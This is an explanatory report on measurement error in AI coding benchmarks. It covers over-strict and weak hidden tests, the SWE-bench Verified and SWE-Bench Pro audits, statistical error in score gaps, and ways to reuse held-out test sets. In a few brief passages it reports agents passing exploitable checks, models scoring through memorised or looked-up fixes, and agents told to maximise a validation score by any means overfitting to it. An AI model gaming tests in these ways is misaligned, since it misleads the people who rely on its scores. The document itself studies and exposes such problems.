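*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) points out that programmers wrote most of the hidden tests in SWE-bench and similar benchmarks to confirm that one fix worked. The programmers had no reason to make sure the tests would accept every other correct fix and reject every wrong one. A hidden test can therefore reject correct code (a *false negative*) or accept wrong code (a *false positive*).

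### Two errors and their effect on a gap

Suppose an agent writes correct code for a share q of its tasks. If the tests reject a share a of correct solutions and accept a share b of wrong ones, then:

Score = q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b

If the tests reject 20% of correct solutions (a) and accept 10% of wrong ones (b), an agent that is right 70% of the time scores 56 + 3 = 59%. The errors also shrink the measured gap between agents. Each extra point of real success adds only 1 − a − b = 0.7 points to the score, so a real difference of 10 points appears as 7.

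Rejecting correct solutions matters more as agents improve. If the tests reject 10% of correct solutions and accept 10% of wrong ones, about 5% of the failures of an agent that is right 30% of the time are correct solutions. For an agent that is right 95% of the time, that share is 68%.

When researchers subtract a hidden-test score from a visible-test score, hidden tests that reject correct code make the gap too wide, so an agent that didn't fit its code to the visible tests looks as if it did. The gap is too narrow when hidden tests accept wrong code. Errors in public tests also matter when researchers compare public and private benchmarks, because overly strict public tests lower the familiar score and can hide inflation.

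A hidden test can be fair even if the agent could not have predicted it. *Relic* (2026) distinguishes hidden test cases from hidden requirements. If the instructions require a program that reads any valid JSON file, testing it on an unusual JSON file is fair. If they require support for JSON and CSV, a hidden test that also requires YAML is unfair because it adds a third format.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

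By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best published score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flawed tasks. It ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported.

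The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow because they required one particular way of writing the fix. In 18.8%, they were too wide because they checked for features the description did not mention. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, and *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) also warns against extending it to all of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI chose those tasks because o3 often failed them, and a faulty test is one reason for failing. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of all 500. The true share may be higher, since nobody reviewed the other 362. It is possible to pass the tests for those 362, because o3 did so consistently, but some might accept wrong code or require a detail that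 o3 had memorized.

Even 82 flawed tasks are enough to explain much of the slowdown. If all 82 were impossible, an agent with no inside knowledge could solve at most 418 of the 500 tasks. That is 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time. OpenAI describes the tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so the real limit was probably somewhat higher.

### When memory supplies the missing detail

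One of the narrow tests belongs to pylint, a program that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. The issue was a request for the diagrams to show *type hints*, notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The project's own fix happened to add a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. If an agent adds type hints to the diagrams without creating a function with that name, the test file stops with an error before checking any diagrams.

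The name `get_annotation` does not appear in the issue. A capable programmer who is new to pylint will probably choose another name and fail, while a model that remembers the project's current code can pass. GPT-5.2 had the same advantage when it recalled the `edit_only` setting from Django's release notes.

Another Django task has a similar flaw. Django's date selector crashed when someone submitted an enormous number as the year, month or day, and the issue's only request was to stop the crash. But the test passes only if the selector returns exactly the text "0-0-0". Aggarwal and Hu note that a fix could reasonably return the submitted values instead, as the selector already does for other invalid dates, but such a fix would fail the test.

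Wide tests can arise when one code change fixes several bugs. A change to SymPy, a mathematics library, addressed three issues about the same function, but the benchmark's task describes only one of them. OpenAI's models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

To see how such flaws affect a gap, let f be the share of tasks whose tests require an unstated detail, and m the chance that the agent supplies it. If the agent's code is otherwise correct in a share q of tasks, then:

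Score = q[(1 − f) + fm]

Suppose the agent's true success rate, q, is 90% and the share of flawed tasks, f, is 16%. On public tasks, the agent remembers half of the missing details and scores 82.8%. On private tasks with the same rate of flaws, it remembers none and scores 75.6%. The 7.2-point gap is a real effect of familiarity, but both scores are below the agent's true success rate. Repairing the tests would raise both scores to 90% and remove the gap without changing what the agent has memorised.

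Hidden tests that depend on unstated details could explain part of the gap between the public and commercial scores on SWE-Bench Pro. Even if both sets of tests are equally strict, agents have more chances to remember or look up those details for a public project.

### How common strict tests are

To estimate the share of over-strict tests, Aggarwal and Hu gave two AI models the description and tests of every task in SWE-bench Verified and the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, not just the tasks that agents had failed. The models judged whether every reasonable correct fix would pass, and the researchers flagged a task only if both models thought some would fail. On 206 tasks where earlier evidence had settled the answer, this method caught 89% of the over-strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the others.

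The method flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-Bench Pro. The 206 known tasks were mostly clear cases, so the error rates may be higher on borderline ones. The false-alarm rate on SWE-Bench Pro is unknown because the researchers had no tasks from it that they knew to be sound.

Aggarwal and Hu then tested the flags by running code. They collected 2,186 failed solutions to flagged SWE-bench Verified tasks from the 30 best submissions on the public leaderboard. An AI model loosened only the test requirements that the task descriptions did not support, and the researchers checked that the new tests still rejected the original buggy code and accepted the reference solution. With the looser tests, 61% of the failed solutions passed.

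Some of those solutions were probably wrong, since loosening any test lets more code through. When the researchers had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of previously failing solutions passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of them, the solutions the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Counting every newly accepted solution as correct would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each submission, raising its score by up to 12 percentage points, but the true correction is likely to be smaller.

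The same change would alter the rank of 28 of the 30 submissions, by up to ten places, but this is less serious than it sounds. Dong et al. (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified are within 3.6 points of each other and statistically tied, so almost any small change to the tests would reorder them. Over-strict tests can therefore make every score too low without showing much about which agent is best.

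### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

After its first audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. In July 2026 it published an audit of that benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks.

In the first review, AI agents investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which sometimes settles a detail that the instructions leave open. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In the second review, five engineers examined each task and formed their own opinions before seeing the filter's analysis.

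| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro, agents and researcher | SWE-Bench Pro, engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 | 286 | 286 |
| Tasks judged flawed | 82 | 200 | 249 |
| Share of those reviewed | 59.4% | 69.9% | 87.1% |
| Share of the benchmark | 16.4% | 27.4% | 34.1% |

OpenAI's headline figures for the two audits have different denominators. The 59.4% is a share of the tasks it reviewed closely, while the 27.4% and 34.1% are shares of the whole benchmark. SWE-Bench Pro did worse on either basis. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

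A model can pass some broken tasks. The best score on the public tasks had reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of 200 broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so the top model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. It may have remembered, looked up, or guessed the missing details. In other cases the tests may have been too easy. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the other review. Adding 30 points to a model's score to correct for the broken tasks would therefore be a mistake.

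Scale AI has since revised the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers spent 404 hours checking problems that AI reviewers had flagged. The team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. This total of 480 is not comparable with OpenAI's 200 or 249, because more than half of the repairs dealt with the grading software or environment. However, 141 of the 480 tasks had tests that required something the instructions did not state.

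One of these tasks is to make vuls, a security scanner, list the applications on a Mac. If the scanner can't read an application's name, it should use the name of the application's folder. Agents used "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". No agent had solved the task in Scale's earlier runs. Once the instructions specified removing ".app", all five systems that tried the task solved it.

Dan and colleagues changed the instructions instead of loosening the tests. They gave each revised instruction to an engineer who had never seen the task or its solution, and kept the revision only if the engineer's code passed the tests. On the remaining 642 tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% without internet access. This shows that nearly all the tasks are now solvable, but it doesn't measure how well Opus 5 would do on new tasks, since the model may have memorized the published fixes.

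### Wrong code that passes

Auditors find over-strict tests more easily than weak ones because failures attract attention. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examines tasks that the makers of Terminal-Bench rejected. On average, agents passed ambiguous tasks 17% of the time and tasks with exploitable checks 41% of the time. An auditor who looked only at the tasks with the lowest pass rates would miss many of the exploitable ones.

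Repairs to Terminal-Bench show both kinds of error. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that after the repairs, the average pass rate rose from 5% to 80% on a task involving a program valid in two languages and fell from 53.3% to 36.7% on a task about page layout. The old checker for the page layout task had no correct answer to compare with, so it had accepted wrong work.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a more systematic search for weak tests in SWE-bench Verified. An AI model first wrote tests for relevant parts of the code that the existing tests never ran. It then wrote fixes that looked plausible but were wrong, and added tests to catch any that the existing tests had accepted. This process strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 tasks. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 solutions that had previously passed, and the scores of the top five agents fell by an average of 14.6 points.

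Some of the new tests may also be too strict, although the method includes a step to keep them from depending on the reference solution. If the estimate is roughly right, weak tests raise scores on SWE-bench Verified by about as much as overly strict tests lower them. An overall score can then be roughly accurate even when many of the individual results are wrong.

### What maintainers would accept

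Another way to check the tests is to ask a project's *maintainers*, who decide which changes it accepts. METR's 2025 review of 18 tasks relied on its own staff. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches (code changes) by AI agents, without knowing who or what had written each one. Their reviews covered 95 tasks and five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

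Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted got an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores were still 24 percentage points lower on average than the automated test scores. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

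The maintainers rejected some patches because they did not fix the bug or broke other code, and in those cases the tests had accepted wrong code. They rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to check, so the rejections do not mean that the tests were wrong half the time. The agents also had no chance to revise their work in response to comments, as a human contributor normally would.

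The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. They would have accepted a failed patch for only one of those tasks. This seems to contradict Aggarwal and Hu, who found that most failed solutions to flagged tasks passed once the tests were loosened. But the sample is small, and the true rate could be as high as about 18%. METR's agents were also older, and weaker agents' failures are more often due to wrong code. The maintainers' standard was stricter than fixing the bug, since a maintainer may reject a patch that works.

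Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark around the maintainers' standard. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers wrote the benchmark's 150 tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. An agent passes only if its code meets every condition the maintainer would insist on before accepting it. These conditions can include staying within the relevant files and writing tests that fail on the old code.

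FrontierCode tries to avoid both errors. Each author wrote a deliberately bad solution to see whether it would pass and an unusual but correct one to see whether it would fail. On some tasks, an AI model also adapts the tests to the agent's choice of function names or error messages. This would solve the pylint problem, but it could let wrong code through if the model adapts the tests too much.

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the 50 hardest tasks, at 13.4%. Part of the difficulty comes from requirements that do not affect what the program does. One task asked for a new function to print all of a program's warnings. When a warning had several lines, Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly, which the maintainer counted as a failure. Users see the same output today, but the lines could end up in different places if someone later changed the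 function.

Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode has 81% fewer false positives than SWE-Bench Pro, but elsewhere they apply the same figure to both false positives and false negatives. Outsiders can't easily check either claim because Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private. Cognition also sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure such agents.

### The dispute over NAEP

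The objection that NAEP and a state's test cover different material resembles an AI developer's objection that a hidden test checks for a feature the task never mentioned. Koretz and Béguin explain that researchers have relied on NAEP anyway, partly because it reflects some agreement about the goals of education.

The objection is much stronger for the pylint test than for NAEP. Nobody who uses pylint's diagrams cares what the programmers named a function, so a failure for that reason isn't evidence that the agent can't fix the program. But the employer in Koretz's example would still care about mathematics that a state left out of its standards. Some unstated coding requirements also matter to users. Issues rarely include an instruction not to break the rest of the program, but anyone who uses the program would want that tested.

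Comparisons with NAEP also have an advantage over most coding comparisons because they use gains, which cancel any constant difference between the tests. A gap between two coding scores at a single moment includes the whole effect of any faulty tests. Tracking the gap from one model to the next would remove that effect only if the faults lowered every model's score by the same number of points. They would lower a newer model's score less if its training data included the missing names.

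## How to estimate and interpret a gap

An agent that is equally good at two sets of tasks will rarely get exactly the same score on both, so researchers need to check that a gap is larger than chance would produce before they look for its cause.

### The standard error of a gap

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample of all the tasks its makers might have used. The *standard error* (SE) is the typical distance between an agent's score on the sample and its average over all those possible tasks. For an agent that solves a share p of n tasks:

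SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

When two scores come from separate sets of tasks, their errors are independent, and the standard error of the gap is:

SE of the gap = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

About 95% of the time, the observed gap will be within 1.96 standard errors of the true one.

In Cursor's study of lookup, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 87.1% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks in the ordinary harness and 73.0% in the restricted one. The standard errors are 1.24 and 1.64 points, so the standard error of the gap is √(1.24² + 1.64²) = 2.06 points. The gap is 14.1 ± 4.0 points, which is far too large to be chance. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, with a margin of 4 or 5 points, so its result is compatible with no loss or with a loss of 4 points.

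### Pairing and repeated runs

The margin of 4.0 points is wider than it needs to be, because both of Opus 4.8's scores come from the same 731 tasks. If the benchmark happens to contain many easy tasks, both scores rise and the effect largely cancels out of the gap. A *paired* comparison takes advantage of this by looking only at the tasks whose result changed. Let b be the share of tasks that the agent solves only in the ordinary harness, and c the share it solves only in the restricted one. Then:

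Gap = b − c

Paired SE = √[(b + c − (b − c)²) / n]

Jain reports the two scores but not b and c. If no task went from failure to success under the restrictions, c is zero, b is 14.1% and the margin is ±2.5 points. If 5% of tasks did, b is 19.1% and the margin is ±3.4 points. Pairing would also make Opus 4.6's result more precise, but probably not enough to distinguish it from zero. If 2% of tasks changed in each direction by luck, the margin would still be about 1.5 points.

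Outsiders often have only the total scores. They can use a rule of thumb from Wang (2025), *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, that the paired standard error of the difference between two models is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. Wang checked this on many pairs of models, including those on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. For a score of 80% on 731 tasks, the rule gives ±2.9 points, which is between the two margins above.

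Chance also enters because an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Miller separates this from the luck of which tasks are in the benchmark:

Variance of the score = (V + W/K) / n

V is the variance of the agent's long-run success rate across tasks, W is the average variance between attempts at the same task, and K is the number of attempts at each task. In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. A second attempt at every task then cuts the variance of the estimate by a third, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. Reducing it further requires more tasks. For the same reason, five attempts at each of 100 tasks are much less informative than one attempt at each of 500.

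Repeated runs help more in a paired comparison, because pairing has already removed much of the variation between tasks. Wang compared two versions of a coding model, trained from the same starting point, on SWE-bench Verified. With one result per task, the difference between them was 1.7 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. With each task's results averaged over five successive stages of training, the difference was 3.5 standard errors.

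The remaining uncertainty also depends on the question. If the question is whether blocking lookup lowers Opus 4.8's score on these 731 tasks, variation between attempts is the only source of error, and enough repeated runs can answer the question. If the question is how well Opus 4.8 repairs software in general, the choice of tasks is another source of error.

### Tasks from the same project

The formulas above assume that tasks are drawn independently, but coding benchmarks usually take many tasks from each of a few projects. An agent that is unusually good at one project will tend to do well on all its tasks. Miller recommends *clustered* standard errors, which allow for such correlations. The clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on a reading test where many questions shared a passage.

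For groups of m tasks each, with a correlation of ρ between results in the same group, the standard error grows by a factor of about:

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The public part of SWE-Bench Pro has 731 tasks from 11 projects, or about 66 per project. A correlation of only 0.05 between tasks from the same project would double the standard error of a model's score on this part. The commercial part has 276 tasks from 18 codebases, and the same correlation would increase the standard error there by about 30%. GPT-5.4's gap between the two parts is 15.7 ± 7.0 points if all tasks are independent, but the margin would grow to ± 10.8 with this correlation. The gap would still be distinguishable from zero, but the 10-point gaps of the two Muse Spark models would not be.

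### Separating familiarity from difficulty

A gap that is clearly larger than chance could still arise because one test is harder than the other. Researchers can account for this with the difference-in-differences method from school testing if they give both tests to several agents, preferably including one that cannot have seen the first test.

Subtracting one agent's gap from another's can be misleading if the agents differ greatly in ability. Suppose an agent that has seen neither test scores 50% on the old one and 40% on the new one, while a stronger agent scores 90% and 75%. Subtraction gives 15 − 10 = 5 points of inflation. But an agent that solves most tasks easily should lose fewer points when tasks get harder, just as able pupils lose fewer points on audit items.

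Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, found that scores on old and new tests are more regularly related after conversion to a *probit* scale. This scale replaces a percentage with the corresponding position on a normal distribution. If harder tasks shift every agent by the same distance on that scale, the calculation is:

| | Old test | New test | Shift |
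|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that has seen neither test | 50%, or 0.00 | 40%, or −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Stronger agent, expected | 90%, or 1.28 | 85%, or 1.03 | −0.25 |
| Stronger agent, observed | 90%, or 1.28 | 75%, or 0.67 | −0.61 |

The stronger agent is now 10 points below its expected score, twice the simple estimate. Comparing agents of similar ability makes the choice of scale less important.

Researchers can't pair one agent's results on two different sets of tasks. They can, however, pair two agents on each set, because the difference between two gaps can be rearranged:

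(A_old − A_new) − (B_old − B_new) = (A_old − B_old) − (A_new − B_new)

Each bracket on the right compares two agents on the same tasks. For example, GPT-5.4's gap on SWE-Bench Pro was 10.9 points larger than Claude Opus 4.6's. The margin is ±10.0 if all four scores are independent, but about ±7.0 by Wang's rule for paired scores. On its own, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But it is the largest of the six pairwise differences among the four models in that comparison, and the largest of six tends to look impressive even if all of them are due to chance.

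### The rebuilt ImageNet

The best-known attempt to separate familiarity from difficulty used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For almost a decade, researchers had compared image-recognition programs on the same photographs and kept the versions that scored best. Many suspected that the programs had come to fit those particular photographs. Recht and colleagues built a new test by repeating the original process. They took 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers the original instructions for checking the labels.

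Every program did worse on the new photographs, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. But the ranking barely changed. The program that had been first, with 82.9%, scored 72.2% and came third. AlexNet, a much older program, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th place. Across all the programs, the new score was approximately:

New score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2

Recht and colleagues divided the gap into overfitting to the old photographs, a difference in difficulty, and sampling error. With 10,000 photographs, sampling error could explain only about one point. The newest programs tended to lose slightly less than older ones. If overfitting were the main cause, they should have lost the most, because they came after the most years of tuning on the same test. Each extra point on the old test went with 1.11 extra points on the new one, so the gains on the old test reflected real progress.

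The remaining explanation was that the new photographs were harder, although the researchers had tried hard to match the old test's difficulty. They tested this by choosing photographs from the same pool in different ways. In the version closest to the original, the programs scored 11.8 points lower on average than on the old test. When the researchers chose the photographs that the most workers had recognised as belonging to their category, the programs scored 2.1 points higher than on the old test. All the photographs had correct labels, yet this detail of the selection process moved the average score by 14 points, as much as the whole gap that needed explaining.

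The experiment can't rule out overfitting in which tuning inflated all the scores by the same amount, because the pattern would look the same. Recht and colleagues note that detecting such overfitting would probably require a second test drawn at random from the original collection and kept hidden for years.

The ImageNet result shows that a test can overstate performance and still rank systems well. Someone who used the old scores to pick the best of several programs would have chosen well, but would have been wrong to expect the winner to recognise 83% of new photographs. A gap that is the same for every system therefore matters a great deal for predicting how often a system will fail, but hardly at all for choosing between systems.

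Rankings are less reliable on coding benchmarks. The image programs had not trained on the test photographs, whereas coding models differ in how many solutions they have memorised or look up. Jain reports SWE-bench Multilingual results for 18 combinations of model and effort setting. When Cursor blocked lookup, Opus 4.6 at its highest setting rose from 15th place to 8th, and Composer 2.5 fell from 9th to last. Many of the scores are close together, so some of the movement is chance, but Composer lost more points than any of the entries ranked near it.

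### How a held-out set wears out

Keeping tasks secret does not keep them useful forever, because a developer can still use the scores to choose between versions of a product.

Testing many systems is fairly harmless if the developer fixes the list in advance. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard result for k systems and n tasks. The probability that any of the k scores is more than ε away from its true value is at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives a margin that covers all the scores at once:

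ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / 2n)

With 500 tasks and δ = 0.05, the margin is 6.1 points for one system and 10.3 points for 1,000 systems. It grows slowly with the number of systems, k, because k is inside a logarithm. Even for one system, it is wider than the usual 95% margin, which is at most 4.4 points here, because the bound holds for any sample size and any true score.

The formula fails if the developer chooses later systems after seeing earlier scores. Blum and Hardt demonstrate this with an attack on a competition in which entrants answer yes-or-no questions and see their total score. An entrant submits many random answer sheets and keeps those that get more than half the questions right. The entrant then makes a final sheet by choosing the most common answer to each question among the kept sheets. Each kept sheet matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote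 combines these small advantages.

With 500 questions and 500 random sheets, the final sheet would score about 71%. It would be right only half the time on new questions, so the error is 21 points, about twice the margin the formula gives for 501 systems. The entrant submitted only 501 sheets, but the final one depended on which of the first 500 scored above half. There are 2⁵⁰⁰ possible patterns, each of which could lead to a different final sheet, so k has to include all of them. The margin then becomes 59 points, which is too wide to be useful.

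This exact attack would not work on a coding benchmark, because a vote among random programs cannot repair software. But developers keep the instructions, tools and settings that raise an agent's score. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) examines software that makes these choices automatically, using the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0. It first optimises an agent on one set of tasks and then introduces new ones. With one optimiser, GEPA, the changes that greatly improved the agent's performance on the first set helped only weakly on the new tasks or even hurt performance there.

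### Revealing less with each score

One way to make a held-out set last longer is to give the developer less information about it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a *reusable holdout*. The developer has a practice set and can examine it freely, but can consult the held-out set only through a program called Thresholdout. For each system the developer submits, the program takes these steps:

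1. It calculates the system's scores on the practice set and the held-out set.
2. If the difference between them is below a threshold, to which it adds a little random noise, it returns the practice score. The developer learns only that the two scores are close.
3. If the difference is larger, it returns the held-out score with some noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

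Dwork and colleagues tried this on artificial data in which the answers were random, so no method could be right more than half the time. A standard procedure chose 500 variables, out of 10,000, that seemed to predict the answers in both the practice and held-out data, then reported over 63% accuracy on the held-out data. When the procedure used the held-out data only through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true 50%.

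The simulation used 10,000 held-out examples and less noise than the mathematical proof requires. The proof is of little help to a benchmark with a few hundred tasks, because its formula calls for more than a million held-out tasks to guarantee 100 answers to within 10 points with 95% confidence, even with a budget of one.

Blum and Hardt's *Ladder* is simpler and suits a public leaderboard. An entrant sees a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, the leaderboard repeats the old score, so entrants learn nothing from small, lucky improvements. For real competitions, Blum and Hardt recommend a version that sets the margin at one paired standard error.

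Under the majority-vote attack, an ordinary leaderboard's error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, but the Ladder's error grows at most with a power of that number's logarithm. Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a photograph-rating competition on the website Kaggle, and it produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own system. Overfitting had been slight in that competition, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm when nobody is exploiting the scores.

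An entrant can get around the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test examples must then grow roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. An AI company that tests many versions of a model privately has a similar advantage.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested an even stricter rule on AI agents that build machine-learning models. After each attempt, the agent learned only whether it had beaten its best result so far. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, so with at most 50 attempts, seven improvements could occur in about 14 million ways. That number replaces k in the formula. The margin after the seventh improvement is 4.7 points with 5,000 test examples, but would be about 15 points with 500.

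Across eight problems, agents with this minimal feedback did at least as well as agents that saw exact scores, so a developer may lose little by accepting such a rule.

### Why reuse often does little harm

The attack shows how bad overfitting could get, but Recht and colleagues found little sign of it after years of ordinary use. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes the same contrast between theory and evidence, although it also notes that researchers commonly tune a model's settings on the same data they use for the final score. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who only check whether a new method clearly beats the old one are unintentionally following something like the Ladder.

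Bertran and colleagues tested another explanation, that successful methods are usually simple enough to describe in a few words. They had one agent develop a model using a validation set, a held-out set for choosing between versions. A second agent then tried to reproduce the result without the validation set, using only a summary of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). The second agent largely succeeded. A summary that short has little room for the quirks of particular test examples.

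The results changed when the researchers let agents read the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of the 102 points where the validation score improved, it was more than 10% better than the score on data the agent had never seen. Those gaps disappeared when a new agent worked from the short summary. This suggests that, for coding benchmarks, repeatedly choosing the best-scoring version is less of a danger than letting an agent see the answers, at least if the developer makes only a modest number of simple changes.

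### When two benchmarks agree

Comparing two tests is useful only if both measure the same domain, and a benchmark's name is weak evidence of what it measures. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They excluded eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had answer-format problems, then compared how each pair of the remaining 48 ranked the models. If labels such as "reasoning" and "knowledge" refer to different abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more than either agrees with a knowledge benchmark.

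For most capability labels, benchmarks with the same label agreed with one another about as well as they agreed with benchmarks under other labels. Reasoning benchmarks, for example, agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with other reasoning benchmarks. But benchmarks of safety behaviour often disagreed even when they had the same label. A benchmark's format, meaning how it collects and scores answers, predicted agreement better than its label did. Formats include multiple choice and free text judged by another AI model. In a regression that included both, the coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared label.

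A new coding benchmark might therefore agree with SWE-bench because both consist of issue reports scored by hidden tests, even if neither is a good measure of other programming work. The same problem arose with the parallel form of Test B, on which pupils did well because it resembled the test they had practised for. Agreement about rank also doesn't show that the scores themselves are accurate, since two benchmarks can put models in the same order even if one inflates every score by 20 points.

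Model size might also explain the finding about reasoning and knowledge. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, shows that abilities inferred from correlations between benchmarks often just reflect model size. The open models that Desai and colleagues tested ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Large models tend to beat small ones at almost everything, which would make scores on any two capability benchmarks correlate. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability. They also left out tasks that take more than one exchange with the model, so their study provides no direct evidence about coding agents.

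### Publishing an audit trail

Outsiders often lack the information for these calculations because most announcements give only a percentage. A paired comparison requires the result for each task, and a clustered standard error requires a record of which project each task came from.

In November 2026, Ganhotra proposed a rule for coding benchmarks: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would also report:

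- how people reviewed the tasks, and which ones they removed;
- which unstated details the tests require;
- what the evaluators did to prevent leaks;
- how much uncertainty remains;
- a second score on the cleaner tasks, if some are cleaner than others.

Ganhotra wants companies to meet the same standard for their internal benchmarks. He points out that OpenAI did not publish which SWE-Bench Pro tasks it judged broken. Other researchers therefore can't exclude those tasks and recalculate old scores.

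Published test results would be more useful if they followed the statistical papers' recommendations. Miller wants reports to include paired differences, their standard errors and the correlations between models' scores. Wang asks leaderboards to release results for each question, ideally from several attempts. Developers would also have to disclose how many versions they tested before choosing one to announce, since nobody can adjust for repeated use of a test without knowing roughly how often it was used.

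Full disclosure conflicts with keeping tasks private, because a transcript or a list of broken tests may give away the answers. But much of the necessary information is safe to publish. For any two agents, the holder of a private benchmark could report how many tasks only the first solved and how many only the second solved, grouped by anonymous project, without revealing any code.
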